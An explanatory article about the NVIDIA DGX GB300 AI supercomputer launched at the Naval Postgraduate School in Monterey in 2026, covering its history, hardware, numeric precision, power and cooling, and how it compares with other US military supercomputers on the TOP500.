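# The NVIDIA DGX GB300 supercomputer at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey

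## What went live at the Navy base in Monterey?

On July 22, 2026, the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, put an NVIDIA DGX GB300 into service. This artificial intelligence (AI) supercomputer has 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in modern AI, and 36 conventional processors (CPUs). NVIDIA, the American company that designs these chips, donated it to the NPS Foundation, a private nonprofit, which installed it on campus. Four people cut the ribbon, according to the school's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026): Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder and chief executive; Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US Pacific Command and a graduate of the school; retired Vice Admiral Ann Rondeau, the school's president; and Hank Plain, who chairs the foundation's board.

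The DGX GB300 is a single system that combines processors, storage, networking and software. It runs on the campus's existing power and water supply, and the school stresses that it has not built a data center. Students, faculty and approved research partners can use the system through the school's own network. Trenton Hancock, the school's chief information officer, expects to have to "carefully manage demand" at first. The ceremony, held during a three-day campus event called Converge @ NPS, marked the end of installation, and most of the research the school has in mind for the machine was still to come.

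### The school and its neighbors

The new computer is for NPS, a tenant on the Navy base in Monterey. News reports often place it at "a Navy base", which is true but a little misleading, because Naval Support Activity Monterey, the organization that runs the base, is in effect a landlord. The Navy set up the organization in 2010 to provide services to its commands on California's central coast, as Hoellwarth (2025) noted in *NSA Monterey Welcomes New Commanding Officer*. It now has more than 15 tenants, in over 160 buildings on 626 acres.

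Two of the other tenants work on weather. The Marine Meteorology Division of the Naval Research Laboratory studies the atmosphere and develops systems that simulate and predict it. The Fleet Numerical Meteorology and Oceanography Center (Fleet Numerical) produces forecasts of weather and sea conditions around the clock for US and coalition forces. The two share a site on an annex off Airport Road, outside the school's compound, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's *NRL Monterey*. The new machine did not go to the Navy's working forecasters, although they are nearby.

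NPS dates from 1909 and has been in Monterey since 1951. It has more than 1,500 resident students and 600 faculty, according to NVIDIA. The students are mostly mid-career military officers from every US service and many foreign countries. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Quick Facts* also lists civilian employees of federal, state and local government, and a small number of defense contractors and enlisted personnel. Most of the faculty are civilians. The school selects students on professional performance and promotion prospects as well as academic record. Nearly all of them come for a master's degree. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Fact Sheet* gives 1,151 master's degrees out of 1,162 degrees awarded, alongside enrollment figures for 2021. Afterwards they return to military jobs, so the typical student using the DGX GB300 will be an officer between postings rather than a career computer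 scientist.

The school has owned a famous computer before, the CDC 1604. Seymour Cray, who became the best-known designer of supercomputers, came to Monterey in January 1960 to supervise the installation of serial number 1 (Laws 2023, *Weather By Computer*). It did about 100,000 computations a second, though only one person could use it at a time. A former director of the school's computer center told Honegger (2005), in *NPS Computing*, that it was some 300 times as powerful as the school's first electronic computer, an NCR 102A that the mathematics department installed in 1953, and that this was the biggest jump the school had ever made. NPS now calls the 1604 the world's first all-solid-state supercomputer, meaning that it used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. That description is generous, since the Computer History Museum's *Typical CDC 1604 installation* describes it as "one of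 the first built with transistors", and the research notes *CDC 1604* list two earlier transistor machines, a Philco from 1958 and an IBM that shipped in November 1959. The 1604's role in weather forecasting is less open to dispute. Navy forecasters borrowed time on it, and in August 1960 they showed the local newspaper a map that it reported as the first surface weather map produced by a computer. They acquired their own 1604 in 1961. By 1964 forecasting and teaching were competing for computer time, so the forecasters built a separate computer center on campus. Their group is now Fleet Numerical, about a mile away.

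### From agreement to launch

The gift grew out of a research agreement signed about twenty months before the launch. On November 19, 2024, Rondeau and Ned Finkle, NVIDIA's vice president of external affairs, signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) at the company's headquarters in Santa Clara. A CRADA is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The Naval Postgraduate School said that the two would collaborate on research, teaching and industry talks, beginning with a tool for simulation and mission planning. The announcement did not mention a supercomputer. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Postgraduate School Leverages AI and Simulation Technologies to Drive Innovation* (2024) is dated December 3, when the announcement came out, so most later accounts date the agreement to December 2024.

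In 2025, under the agreement, the school opened one of NVIDIA's first two AI Technology Centers in the United States. The center had NVIDIA products well before the DGX GB300 arrived: other DGX systems, small Jetson computers of the kind used in robots, and Omniverse, software for building detailed simulations of real places and equipment.

NVIDIA announced the grant of the larger machine on October 28, 2025, at its conference in Washington, according to the NPS Foundation's *Naval Postgraduate School and NVIDIA GTC DC 2025 Recap* (2025). Martin wrote on the company's blog, in *NVIDIA, NPS Commission the Navy's AI Flagship for Training Tomorrow's Leaders*, that the system would "soon be operational". Despite the title, the commissioning was still nine months off. In *Accelerating AI at NPS*, the NPS Foundation said that NVIDIA would deliver the machine once the Secretary of the Navy had accepted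 it. The foundation expected the system to be fully installed and running by the end of 2025, but it launched almost seven months after that. In its July announcement, the school thanked three suppliers, Vertiv, DDN and VAST Data, for helping to speed up the deployment, and did not explain the delay.

### "First" and "largest"

Two descriptions of the machine circulated on launch day. NPS called it the first DGX GB300 in the US military, and Nextgov's *Naval Postgraduate School launches AI supercomputer in first for military* made only that claim. Seck (2026) went further in *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base*, published by Military Times. The headline uses "largest" and the opening sentence uses "most powerful", and Seck attributes neither to anyone. The Next Web's *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* combines the two descriptions,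 calling the machine the first of its kind in the military and, "for the moment", the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer.

"First" and "largest" are different claims. "First" concerns a product and a date, and it would hold even if the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) owned a dozen bigger computers of other makes. "Largest" compares the system with every other computer the military has, and it means little without a stated measure. That measure could be the number of processors, the memory or the speed, which itself depends on the kind of arithmetic. NVIDIA had an obvious commercial interest in claiming "largest", but in its account of the launch it called the system "one of the world's most powerful AI platforms" and did not rank it against other military machines.

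### Processors, petaflops and precision

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time. There is no official speed threshold, and a phone today would be faster than the supercomputers of the 1960s. Modern supercomputers get their speed by splitting a problem into many pieces and working on them simultaneously.

The DGX GB300 has two kinds of processor: CPUs (central processing units), which prepare and direct the work, and GPUs (graphics processing units), which do most of the arithmetic. A CPU is the general-purpose chip found in any laptop. It is good at long chains of varied instructions in which each step depends on the one before. A GPU has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same calculation for millions of pixels. GPUs also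 suit AI, because a neural network consists mostly of very large tables of numbers that the computer multiplies together, and weather models, which apply the same equations at every point of a grid.

The usual unit of supercomputer speed is the petaflop. A "flop" is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part, and a one-petaflop machine does a million billion of these operations every second. A person doing one calculation a second, nonstop, would need about 32 million years to match one second of its work. A thousand petaflops make an exaflop.

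A figure in petaflops is incomplete without the precision, which is the number of bits (ones and zeros) the computer uses to store each number. FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists traditionally use for simulation, stores π as 3.141592653589793, which is correct to sixteen digits. A 4-bit format has only sixteen possible patterns of bits. In FP4, the version used in AI, those patterns stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, together with their negatives. The nearest value to π is 3, which is also the nearest value to 2.6 and 3.4.

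Such crude rounding would ruin many physical simulations, where each step starts from the result of the last and small errors can build up over thousands of steps. AI models tolerate it well because their output depends on billions of stored numbers at once, so an error in any one of them usually matters little. The chip also reduces the rounding error by keeping a shared multiplier for each small group of 4-bit numbers, so the same sixteen patterns can represent values around 0.03 in one group and around 300 in another. Short numbers speed up the computation because they take up less memory, move faster between chips and need simpler circuits.

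The Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300* lists speeds of 1,080 petaflops for 4-bit arithmetic and 360 for 8-bit, both "dense", meaning that the chips process every number. It gives no FP64 figure. Comparing speeds across formats can easily mislead. The 4-bit figure is about ten trillion times the 100,000 computations a second of Cray's CDC 1604, but the 1604 worked with 48-bit numbers, and a 4-bit multiplication is a far smaller job.

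The difference between training an AI model and running it matters for what the school can do with the machine. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. In training, the computer feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one accordingly. It repeats this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. Running the model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the parameters. The computer does the multiplications once for each word or piece of a word in its answer to a question.

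Training a language model takes far more computation than inference. Each piece of text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic in training, and the training text may run to trillions of pieces. Training also needs more memory. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into about 4 gigabytes if each parameter takes 4 bits, so a good laptop can run it. Training the same model by the standard method takes about 128 gigabytes, not counting the examples, because the computer has to hold more precise copies of the parameters and a running record of how each one has been changing.

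## How does the machine work, and what power and water does it need?

The DGX GB300's processors sit in 18 compute trays, which are flat metal drawers stacked in a rack. Each tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Lenovo, which sells the same hardware under the name GB300 NVL72, lists each tray as about 44 centimeters wide, 77 centimeters deep and just over 4 centimeters high, with a weight of 29 kilograms. Each tray is a separate computer with its own operating system, network cards and solid-state drives.

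Nine more trays in the same rack hold switches, the chips that pass data between the GPUs. The rack has power shelves, which convert the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts. A metal bar at the back carries the current to the trays. At peak, the trays draw 135 kilowatts (kW), which is about 2,700 amps at that voltage. An ordinary household circuit in the United States carries 15 or 20 amps.

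The Naval Postgraduate School shows the machine as three racks, with the compute components in the left one and support components in the center and right ones. Vertiv (2026), which supplied the racks, power equipment and cooling, also describes three racks. In the standard version of that product, according to Vertiv's brochure, one support rack houses network switches, leak detection, more power shelves and the units that pump the coolant, and the other is for storage. The Next Web's description of the machine as "a single liquid-cooled rack" is also right in that one rack contains every GPU and CPU, but that rack could not run without the equipment in the other two.

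### How NVLink joins the GPUs

A large AI model does not fit into the memory of one GPU, so the software spreads it over several. The GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow connection would leave them idle most of the time. NVIDIA's connection for this purpose is NVLink. Each GPU has 18 NVLink links, and NVIDIA gives their combined capacity as 1.8 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second (TB/s), counting both directions. The total for all 72 GPUs is about 130 TB/s.

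Each of the nine switch trays has two switch chips with 72 ports each, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the machine's predecessor, the DGX GB200, which has the same layout. Each GPU has 18 links, so it can connect to all 18 switch chips, and data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. The links run through copper cables at the back of the rack. Copper carries signals this fast only over short distances, which is one reason for packing 72 GPUs so tightly.

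NVLink also lets the GPUs share memory. In an ordinary group of networked computers, a program has to request data stored on another computer by sending a message and waiting for the reply. In the DGX GB300, a program running on one GPU can read another GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA says that the 72 GPUs act "as a single massive GPU", and programmers can treat them as one, but the speed of access depends on where the data is stored. A GPU reads its own memory at 8 TB/s. It can read another GPU's memory at no more than 0.9 TB/s, the capacity of its links in one direction. Memory attached to the CPUs is slower still, at about 0.2 TB/s for each GPU when all of them use it at once. Programmers therefore try to keep data close to the GPU that will use it.

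Even so, NVLink is much faster than a normal network. The network card that connects each GPU to machines outside the rack moves about 0.1 TB/s in each direction, a ninth of NVLink's speed.

### One multiplication on 72 GPUs

Each GPU multiplies a neural network's matrices, or tables of numbers, using up to 640 Tensor Cores. These circuits multiply two small matrices in a single instruction instead of number by number. A large multiplication must be split first among the GPUs and then, inside each GPU, into pieces small enough for the Tensor Cores.

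Suppose that a model has to multiply a table with 7,500 rows and 72,000 columns by a square table of 72,000 by 72,000. The first table might represent 7,500 pieces of text, and the second might hold 5.2 billion of the model's parameters. To get one entry of the answer, the computer takes a row of the first table and a column of the second, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the 72,000 products. The answer has 540 million entries, so the whole job takes about 78 trillion operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. The GPUs can share it like this:

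1. The software cuts the first table into 72 vertical strips of 1,000 columns and the second into 72 horizontal strips of 1,000 rows. Each GPU gets one strip of each.
2. Each GPU multiplies its two strips. The result is a table of the full size, with 540 million entries, but every entry is the sum of only 1,000 of the 72,000 products.
3. The GPUs add the 72 partial tables together over NVLink. Each GPU collects all the partial versions of one seventy-second of the answer, adds them up and sends the finished piece to the others.
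4. Every GPU now has the complete answer and can start on the next step.

With 8-bit numbers, one GPU at its peak speed would need about 15.6 milliseconds for this multiplication. When 72 GPUs share it, the arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds, but adding up the partial tables takes far longer. If each entry takes two bytes, a partial table is about 1.08 gigabytes (GB). The cloud-computing company Verda timed this kind of addition on a full rack of the same type and measured 2.9 milliseconds for tables of about this size (*NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, 2026). The total is about 3.1 milliseconds, so 72 GPUs finish the job about five times as fast as one.

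The ordinary network cards run at a ninth of the speed, so the addition alone would take about 26 milliseconds over them. Using one GPU would then be faster than using all 72.

There are better ways to divide the work. If each GPU has the whole first table and 1,000 columns of the second, it can produce 1,000 finished columns of the answer, with nothing to add up. Programmers combine the two methods to make additions less frequent, and have the GPUs start the next calculation while data is still moving. Larger transfers are also faster. In Verda's test, the effective speed rose from 727 GB/s with one-gigabyte tables to 919 GB/s with 16-gigabyte tables, roughly the full rated speed of the links. The machine therefore works best on large jobs, and a small job may run just as well on a few GPUs.

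### Memory and speed

The GPUs have 20 terabytes of memory between them and can read it at a combined 576 TB/s. The CPUs have another 17 terabytes, which they read at 14 TB/s, according to NVIDIA. The specifications list the total of 37 terabytes as "fast memory", but reading all of the GPUs' memory takes about 35 milliseconds, while reading all of the CPUs' smaller memory takes 1.2 seconds.

For many uses of AI, these figures matter as much as petaflops. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the GPUs have to read the parameters from memory for each new word but do only a little arithmetic with each one, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Serving many users at once is more efficient because the GPUs can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

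The school and NVIDIA give the following peak speeds, in petaflops:

| Format | Dense, whole machine | Sparse, whole machine | Dense, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (4-bit) | 1,080 | 1,440 | 15 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 360 | 720 | 5 |

The sparse figures assume that many of the model's parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, typically two in every group of four. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so the chip can skip those multiplications. The sparse figures include the skipped operations as though the chip had done them.

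Dense figures are fairer because ordinary models do not have zeros in this pattern. Engineers have to create it by setting half of the parameters to zero and then training the model further to recover accuracy, and the model may still end up less accurate than before. Sparse figures can also distort comparisons between chips. According to NVIDIA, the previous Blackwell chip had a peak FP4 speed of 10 petaflops dense and 20 sparse, and the Blackwell Ultra in the school's machine has 15 and 20, so the sparse figures do not show the 50% increase in dense speed.

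NVIDIA's product page for the DGX GB300 lists an FP8 speed of 720 petaflops "without sparsity", which is almost certainly a mistake. The company's table for the chip gives 5 petaflops dense and 10 sparse. At 5 petaflops each, 72 chips reach 360 petaflops, the dense figure that the school uses.

Even the dense figures are theoretical maximums. They are the number of circuits multiplied by their top clock speed and by the operations each can do per tick, but Verda notes that power limits keep the GPUs from holding that clock speed. Time spent moving data reduces the speed further. In the example above, the 72 GPUs average about 25 petaflops, or 7% of their 8-bit peak, although a well-written program would do much better. The peak is also far lower for longer numbers. NVIDIA lists only 0.1 petaflops for the whole rack in the 64-bit arithmetic used for traditional simulation.

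### Storage and software

The fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the machine also needs permanent storage. A training program reads its examples from this storage. It also periodically saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint, so that a fault late in a long run doesn't wipe out all the work.

DDN and VAST Data supplied storage systems for the school. According to NVIDIA, DDN contributed "high-performance data infrastructure", which is meant to deliver files fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. VAST Data's platform gives researchers access to data in several places, including cloud services and equipment in the field. NVIDIA does not say how much either system can store or how the school divides the work between them. The compute trays also have their own drives. Lenovo's default configuration has four per tray, which would total about 276 terabytes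 across the rack. In the predecessor machine, similar drives hold temporary copies of data that the GPUs are about to use.

NVIDIA's Mission Control software runs the system. It assigns GPUs to the jobs that users submit, monitors the hardware and helps restart work after a failure. A large part of the task is dividing the machine among the many potential users on campus. Administrators can give a big project many GPUs, or split a single GPU into up to seven parts with 34 GB of memory each. If they split all 72 GPUs seven ways, the machine could run 504 small jobs at once.

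Many users will not need the DGX GB300 because the school's existing supercomputer, Hamming, handles both traditional simulation and AI. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Research Computing (AI-HPC)* recommends Hamming as the starting point for most users.

### Power

The compute components draw about 135 kW at peak use, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. Lenovo gives the same figure as the rack's design power, but says the draw can reach 155 kW, depending on the work. The 72 GPUs account for most of this, at up to 100.8 kW. Each can use up to 1.4 kW, about as much as a small electric heater. The CPUs can use up to another 11 kW, and the switches, network cards and fans use most of the rest.

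The machine's power draw can change abruptly. During training, all the GPUs tend to calculate at once and then pause at the same time to exchange results, so their demand for power rises and falls together. Sudden swings of this size strain a building's electrical system. NVIDIA smooths them by storing some energy inside the rack and, at times, by having the GPUs burn power just to keep the load from dropping too fast. At Monterey, a Vertiv battery system also sits between the building's supply and the machine.

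The school expects daily operations to average between 50% and 80% of peak capacity. Running at 135 kW nonstop for a year would take 1,183 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the percentages refer to power, the machine will use between 590 and 950 MWh a year, about as much as 55 to 90 average American homes.

This covers only the compute components. The storage and network equipment in the support racks also need power, as do the coolant pumps, the fans on the rack doors and whatever equipment cools the water on the roof. The batteries lose at least 3 kW when the compute rack is at full load, based on Vertiv's stated efficiency of up to 97.5%. The whole installation could therefore use more than 950 MWh, but the school has not published a total.

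### From the chip to the roof

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat within a space the size of a large wardrobe. Older data centers could cool their racks with air because each rack drew far less power, around 20 kW according to NVIDIA. To carry away 135 kW with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to push about 11 cubic meters of air through the rack every second. Water can carry the same heat with a tiny fraction of that volume.

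Liquid flows through cold plates, which are metal plates that sit directly on the GPUs and CPUs. It picks up heat and leaves through a vertical pipe at the back of the rack. A heat exchanger then transfers the heat to a second loop of water without mixing the two liquids, and the first liquid returns to the chips. Pumps send the water in the second loop up to the roof to cool before it returns to the heat exchanger. Both loops are closed, so they reuse the same liquid. Keeping them separate protects the chips, because the narrow channels in the cold plates need cleaner liquid than the water in a building's pipes.

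The school has three Vertiv coolant distribution units, which contain the heat exchangers. Each can handle 121 kW, and Vertiv says it sized the unit for exactly this type of rack. By Lenovo's figures, liquid carries away about 90% of the heat in such a rack, and 90% of 135 kW is 121.5 kW. In the standard package, two units share the load and the third is a spare, which leaves plenty of margin.

The remaining 10% of the heat comes from parts without cold plates, such as drives and some of the network equipment, which fans cool with air. The Naval Postgraduate School mentions only "a bank of fans" at the back of the cabinet for the support components. According to Vertiv's *Redefining national defense with AI*, the installation also has rear-door units that cool the air as it leaves the racks, so most of its heat stays out of the room.

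The amount of water in motion follows from the amount of heat. Warming one kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,190 joules, and 135 kW is 135,000 joules a second. If the water warms by 10°C on its way through, the flow has to be:

135,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10) ≈ 3.2 kilograms, or 3.2 liters, a second

That flow would fill a bathtub in about a minute, but it is a rate of circulation and doesn't measure how much water the school uses up. Once the loops are full, they need only an occasional top-up.

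Whether the machine consumes water depends on how its heat is released on the roof, and neither the school nor Vertiv has described this. Dry coolers blow outside air over pipes without evaporating any water. They could work in Monterey's mild climate because the rack accepts water as warm as 45°C. Cooling towers evaporate some water, which removes heat very effectively but requires a constant fresh supply. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, can release its heat either way. Vertiv's reference to the building's "chilled water supply" suggests a chiller, and the school's comparison of the system to a car radiator suggests dry cooling, but neither phrase is conclusive.

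The words "closed loop" also do not establish whether cooling the machine evaporates water. NLR, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Colorado, also has a closed loop in its supercomputer center, and that loop can release heat through cooling towers as well as a dry system, according to NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Cooling System Energy Efficiency*. NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Warm-Water Liquid Cooling* confirms that the site relies on evaporation.

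Evaporating a liter of water takes about 2.4 million joules. If the school's roof equipment removed all the heat by evaporation, heat from the compute components at 50% to 80% of peak power would evaporate roughly 2,400 to 3,800 liters (630 to 1,000 gallons) a day, about what two or three American households use. A cooling tower would need somewhat more because operators have to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

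### "Not a data center"

The Naval Postgraduate School says it has not built a data center, in the usual sense of a building, or a large part of one, that exists to house computers and has its own heavy-duty power and cooling. The school added one machine to an existing computer room. A 100-megawatt site of the kind the Pentagon is planning would draw about 740 times as much power as the compute rack in Monterey.

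By using the existing room and utilities, the school avoided constructing a new building, which could have taken years. The room is also close to the people who will use the machine.

The school's old computer room, which Vertiv says "was built for an earlier era of IT", could not have handled a liquid-cooled rack with this much power in so little space. A general contractor worked with Vertiv, NVIDIA and the school's staff to upgrade the room's power and cooling, connect the new equipment to the building's water and anchor the racks to the floor against earthquakes. Vertiv's standard package covers only the racks and their cooling, so customers have to arrange any work on the building.

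## Is it the US military's largest supercomputer?

The DGX GB300 may be the fastest machine the US military has disclosed at the low precision that AI uses, but it is far from the largest by the standard ranking of supercomputers, which uses 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). At that precision, its 72 GPUs have a combined peak of 0.1 petaflops. The Navy's Blueback supercomputer in Mississippi reached 10.3 petaflops, about 100 times as much, in a test using only its CPUs.

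The machine in Monterey also draws less power and has less memory than some other US military supercomputers. Carpenter, an Army supercomputer in Vicksburg, Mississippi, draws 1,100 kW according to TOP500 (2026), about eight times as much as the school's compute rack. The U.S. Navy announced Blueback with 538 tebibytes of memory (about 590 terabytes), 16 times the 37 terabytes in the DGX GB300.

### Where the claim came from

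Military Times gave no source for calling the machine the military's largest. The only superlative that Seck presents as someone else's is that the DGX GB300 is "billed as the highest-performing AI processing system available for enterprises". That describes a commercial product, and any customer with enough money can buy one or several, so it doesn't show who has the largest computer. Seck also interviewed Captain Michael Owen, who leads the school's AI task force, but Owen doesn't rank the machine against others in the military in any of his quoted remarks.

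Neither NVIDIA nor the Naval Postgraduate School claimed that it is the US military's largest supercomputer. The school compares the machine with what it had before, promising research "at scales and speeds previously unavailable at NPS".

The Navy has claimed the title for another computer, Narwhal, in more careful words. In a photo caption in *DSRC Supercomputer Tour*, Hoffmann (2021) called it "the largest unclassified supercomputer in the Department of Defense" and gave its number of processor cores and its peak speed, 12.8 petaflops. Readers could check that claim, and the word "unclassified" excluded any machines that the Navy could not discuss.

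### How the TOP500 ranks supercomputers

The TOP500 is a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, as measured by one test. Its organizers have published it twice a year since 1993. Owners run the test themselves and choose whether to submit the result, so the list omits secret machines and many commercial ones.

The test is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. A set of two is easy to solve by hand. Given 2x + y = 7 and 4x + 5y = 17, subtracting twice the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 3y = 3, so y is 1 and x is 3. HPL does this with millions of equations and as many unknowns. It removes the unknowns one after another and then works backwards to find their values. For n equations, the number of operations is about:

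⅔n³ + 2n²

Dividing that number by the time in seconds gives the measured speed, which the TOP500 calls Rmax. The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical limit. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic.

Blueback's CPUs solved 7,207,680 equations, according to TOP500. The table of coefficients has 52 trillion entries of eight bytes each, or 416 terabytes in total. Solving the equations takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so at 10.3 petaflops the run lasted about 6.7 hours. The GPUs in Monterey would need 29 days at their theoretical peak, and the table would be 11 times the size of the machine's memory.

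HPL is a favorable test for most supercomputers because nearly all of its work is multiplying tables of numbers, which modern processors do very efficiently. Many simulations instead spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. The TOP500 organizers publish a second ranking for that kind of work, HPCG, on which scores are far lower. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads both rankings, reached 2,198 petaflops on HPL and only 22 on HPCG, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Weak 64-bit arithmetic would handicap the DGX GB300 less on such work, since memory speed is the main limit.

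### The machine's 64-bit speed

NVIDIA's FP64 figure of 0.1 petaflops appears to cover only the GPUs. The rack's 36 CPUs, which have 2,592 cores in total, can also do 64-bit arithmetic. At 3.1 gigahertz and 16 operations per core per clock cycle, they would add about 0.13 petaflops, more than the GPUs provide. A fairer total is therefore 0.23 petaflops, and Blueback's measured speed is about 45 times that.

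The machine is still much too slow for the TOP500. The slowest system on the November 2026 list reached 2.857 petaflops, up from 2.662 in June, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The school would need 13 of these racks to reach that speed, even if all ran at their theoretical peak.

NVIDIA's previous model, the GB200, was much faster in FP64. The company lists the GB200 rack, which also has 72 GPUs, at 2.88 petaflops, 29 times the figure for the GB300. Test results support the GB200 figure. The June 2026 list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives a measured speed of 7.51 petaflops for Beta, a GB200 system owned by the research consortium Empire AI. Beta's core count matches three racks exactly, so each rack averaged about 2.5 petaflops.

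NVIDIA cut the FP64 circuits because they take up space and power that the chip can use for AI. A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines every significant bit of one with every significant bit of the other. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, so multiplying two of them takes about 53 × 53, or 2,809, elementary steps. The usual 8-bit AI format has four significant bits, which reduces this to 16. The actual saving is smaller, though still large, because real chips share some circuitry between formats. In exchange, the new GPUs have their 50% lead in dense 4-bit speed and, according to NVIDIA, are twice as fast as their predecessors at attention, the step in which a language model relates the words in a text to each other. Most buyers of such racks run AI models and would hardly notice the loss of FP64.

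### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Software can recover part of the lost speed. A program can cut each 64-bit number into short slices, multiply the slices on the GPU's fast AI circuits and add up the results. Long multiplication works the same way, using only single-digit products. To work out 47 × 86, one can calculate 4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6, shift each result by the right number of places, and add 3,200 + 240 + 560 + 42 to get 4,042. The Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues developed the best-known slicing method, and NVIDIA offers a version in its mathematics software.

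The drawback is the number of multiplications. An 8-bit whole number can hold a slice of seven bits plus a sign, so 53 significant bits need eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of the other would take 64 multiplications, but the program can skip the 28 whose products are too small to affect the answer, which leaves 36.

NVIDIA also reduced the GB300's 8-bit integer speed, to 24 quadrillion operations per second for the whole rack. Dividing that by 36 gives at most 0.67 petaflops of emulated FP64.

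The 8-bit format for non-whole numbers (FP8) is a better choice on this machine. Each slice holds only about four bits, so a 64-bit number needs 14 slices and the program has to keep 105 products. But the machine does 360 petaflops of dense FP8 arithmetic, and dividing that by 105 gives a theoretical ceiling of about 3.4 petaflops. That would be 34 times the GPUs' own FP64 speed and just above the TOP500 entry mark. The actual speed would be lower, because splitting the numbers and adding the results also take time. Newer methods need fewer multiplications and could raise the ceiling substantially, perhaps to near Blueback's measured speed.

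Emulation works only for multiplying large tables of numbers, though. It would greatly help with HPL and some problems in chemistry and engineering, but many other simulations, including most weather models, spend little time on such multiplications.

### The Pentagon's other supercomputers

The Department of Defense buys most of its large research computers through the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP). The program has five supercomputing centers, which serve users across the military. The table compares the Monterey system with some of the systems at these centers, in petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic.

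| System | Operator | Measured on HPL | Theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | Army, Mississippi | 11.62 | 12.47 |
| Blueback, CPU part | Navy, Mississippi | 10.30 | 11.09 |
| CATT | Army, Mississippi | 8.27 | 8.87 |
| Narwhal | Navy, Mississippi | 8.02 | 11.50 |
| Onyx | Army, Mississippi | 6.32 | 7.46 |
| Blueback, GPU part | Navy, Mississippi | 6.04 | 8.02 |
| Army Research Laboratory system (2025) | Army, Maryland | 4.87 | 6.84 |
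| Nautilus | Navy, Mississippi | 3.90 | 8.16 |
| Flyer | Air Force, Ohio | – | 8.7 |
| Raven (classified) | Air Force, Ohio | – | about 5.3 |
| DGX GB300 | NPS, California | – | 0.1 (0.23 with CPUs) |

The measured figures come from Meuer and colleagues, TOP500's *Navy DSRC*, and TOP500's pages on the Army Research Laboratory's system and Blueback's GPU part. In June 2026 Carpenter ranked 168th in the world and Blueback's CPU part 181st. Only 27 new systems joined the list in November, the fewest in its history, so both ranks have probably changed little.

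Blueback is one supercomputer, but the Navy tested its two parts separately. Their measured speeds add up to 16.3 petaflops, which makes Blueback a better candidate than Carpenter for the Pentagon's largest disclosed machine, although a single run across both parts would probably not reach that total.

Measured speeds are a better guide than theoretical peaks. In the test, Blueback's CPUs reached 93% of their theoretical peak and Nautilus reached only 48%. Blueback was therefore 2.6 times as fast as Nautilus, although its peak is only 1.4 times as high.

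The figures for Flyer and Raven are less certain. They come from a blog post, *8.7 Petaflops Bring Hypersonics, AI, and Next-Generation Aircraft Design* (2026), which puts Flyer at 8.7 petaflops and the two machines together at 14. Flyer cost $20 million, and the Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned it on June 18, 2026, five weeks before the launch in Monterey. The speed is presumably a theoretical FP64 peak, as is usual for such announcements.

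### Which is fastest for AI?

The comparison changes when the systems calculate with lower-precision numbers. Blueback's GPU part is the closest rival among the Pentagon's disclosed systems. It uses the MI300A, an AMD chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. The TOP500 counts each of the chip's 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU blocks as a core, so the 32,256 cores it lists for this part of Blueback equal exactly 128 chips.

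AMD lists the MI300A's peak dense FP8 performance as 1.96 petaflops, so 128 of them reach about 251 petaflops. The DGX GB300 reaches 360, about 1.4 times as much. The ratio is the same for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, with about 180 petaflops for the DGX GB300 and 126 for the MI300As.

The DGX GB300 looks much further ahead when measured by its 4-bit speed of 1,080 petaflops, which is 4.3 times Blueback's FP8 speed. This comparison is fair for running models that work well with 4-bit numbers, because Blueback's MI300A chips have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. It is less fair for training, where most researchers still use 8 or 16 bits for at least part of the work.

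Blueback, the Navy's machine, can read memory faster overall. Each of its 128 MI300A chips reads at 5.3 terabytes a second, for a total of about 680, against 576 for the GPUs in Monterey. Blueback could therefore in principle do slightly better when a language model answers a single user. But the DGX GB300 passes data between chips much faster. Its NVLink connections carry 0.9 terabytes a second for each GPU, while Blueback's Slingshot network carries about 0.025 per connection, although Blueback chips inside the same computer have faster links. The school's machine should therefore be more than 1.4 times as fast on one large AI job that needs every chip.

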